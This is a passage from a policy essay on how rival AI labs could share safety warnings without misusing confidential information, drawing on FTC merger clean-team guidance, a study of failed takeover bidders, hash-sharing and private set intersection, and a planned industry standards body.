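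The FTC recommends that clean teams include nobody responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy, and that outside lawyers vet every member. If other staff need the team's conclusions, they should get a lawyer-reviewed report that combines the figures and hides whose they are. When the talks end, everyone should follow the agreement's instructions for destroying documents. The FTC says that requiring bidders to also destroy their own analysis of the confidential data reduces the risk of misuse.

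An AI lab could follow most of this advice when it receives a warning about what a rival's model can do. Its clean team would read the warning and tell everyone else only which defences to prepare. The lab would find it harder to accept destroying the team's analysis, because a good safety test based on a warning may be useful for years.

Merging companies also know that officials may read their files. While reviewing one merger, the FTC found that the chief executives of a hair transplant company and its rival had repeatedly exchanged details of future products, price floors and expansion plans. It did not challenge the merger but charged the company over the exchange. Labs that share warnings face no such routine review.

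There is little direct evidence on how well clean teams keep secrets, but good evidence that companies learn from the secrets they see in merger talks. In *Learning from Peers’ Private Information*, Afrin (2022) studied friendly takeovers that American bidders announced between 1986 and 2015 but never completed. The bidder's staff would typically have examined the target's technology, new products and customer contracts under a nondisclosure agreement before the deal collapsed. Afrin matched 532 failed bidders with similar companies that had not announced a bid. The bidders later got 1.41 more patents than the matched companies, a difference equal to 9.72% of the sample average.

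A company that bids for an innovative rival may already be moving into the rival's field, which could explain some of the extra patents. But Afrin found no such gain among hostile bidders, who presumably had similar ambitions but whose targets had little reason to show them anything. The gain also appeared when friendly deals failed for outside reasons, such as a regulator's intervention. It was larger when the bidder and target held similar kinds of patents, which would make sense if the bidder's engineers understood what they had seen. The targets' own patenting declined.

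Afrin points out that nondisclosure agreements don't cover what employees remember. The study compares friendly bids with hostile ones, so it can't show whether bidders that used clean teams learned less. But it suggests that a promise of confidentiality is not enough when the recipient does similar research. It also confirms that such a test needs a lot of data, since Afrin detected an effect on research by combining hundreds of failed deals over thirty years. The result doesn't show that any particular bidder misused a secret.

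### Sharing less

A lab has less to prove if it receives less information from its rivals. Two labs can compare hashes to find out whether the same attacker has targeted them both. Technology companies have done this for years with other harmful material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. When one member finds such a video, it adds the hash, and the others can look for matches on their own services.

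Small changes can prevent a hash match. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, members added more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video to the database. Rewording a jailbreak is easier than editing a video, so hashes would probably catch only attackers who reuse their prompts.

Hashes can also reveal more than the sender intended. The older and still common form of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a lab that received a hashed address could hash every possible one within minutes and find the match. A technique called private set intersection avoids this. Each lab scrambles its own list with a secret key, then the other lab scrambles it again with a different key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an address on both lists ends up with the same code. The labs can find the matches while learning little else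 about each other's lists. A dishonest lab could still add the addresses of a rival's likely customers to its own list to see which ones matched.

Matching does not work for warnings about what a model can do, because someone has to understand a warning to act on it. A neutral body could remove some of the details first. The FTC suggests using an independent agent to combine and mask sensitive data in merger talks, but warns that hiding identities takes more effort in a market with a few well-known companies. Frontier AI is such a market, since an anonymous warning to one Forum member could only have come from one of the other five.

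The labs have at least started to decide what to hold back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme that divides the results of biological safety tests into information for the public, for trusted experts only, and for labs to keep private.

Instead of sending labs a warning, the neutral body could hide its subject by sending them 20 tests a month, only one of which was based on the warning. A lab whose model passed them all would not know which test that was. Running the other 19 would cost money, though many might be worth running anyway.

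### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that might do some of this work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator.

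*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. None of these functions specifically covers how a lab handles a rival's warning, but a certified auditor could check a lab's wall along with its other controls.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the working group has not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The group has not settled the membership rules either, and the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta, which has signed the Forum's sharing agreement. A board member of the OpenAI Foundation is among the people being discussed as scientific advisers. A body that held several labs' secrets would need strict rules about such ties.

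FINRA has powers that the new body may lack. Most American brokerages must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC oversees it. The three labs originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan reports that the labs' plan does not yet specify any enforcement powers. If membership is voluntary and there are no fines, a lab that misuses a warning risks losing V but not F.

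The labs may also go ahead without the antitrust exemption that Schiff and Banks proposed. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The bill's requirement for internal controls would put little pressure on labs that thought they didn't need the exemption.

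Congress is also considering a public regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create one in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. A regulator would have no product of its own to improve with what it learned. If Congress also gave it the power to inspect labs' records, it could check a barrier whether or not the lab agreed.
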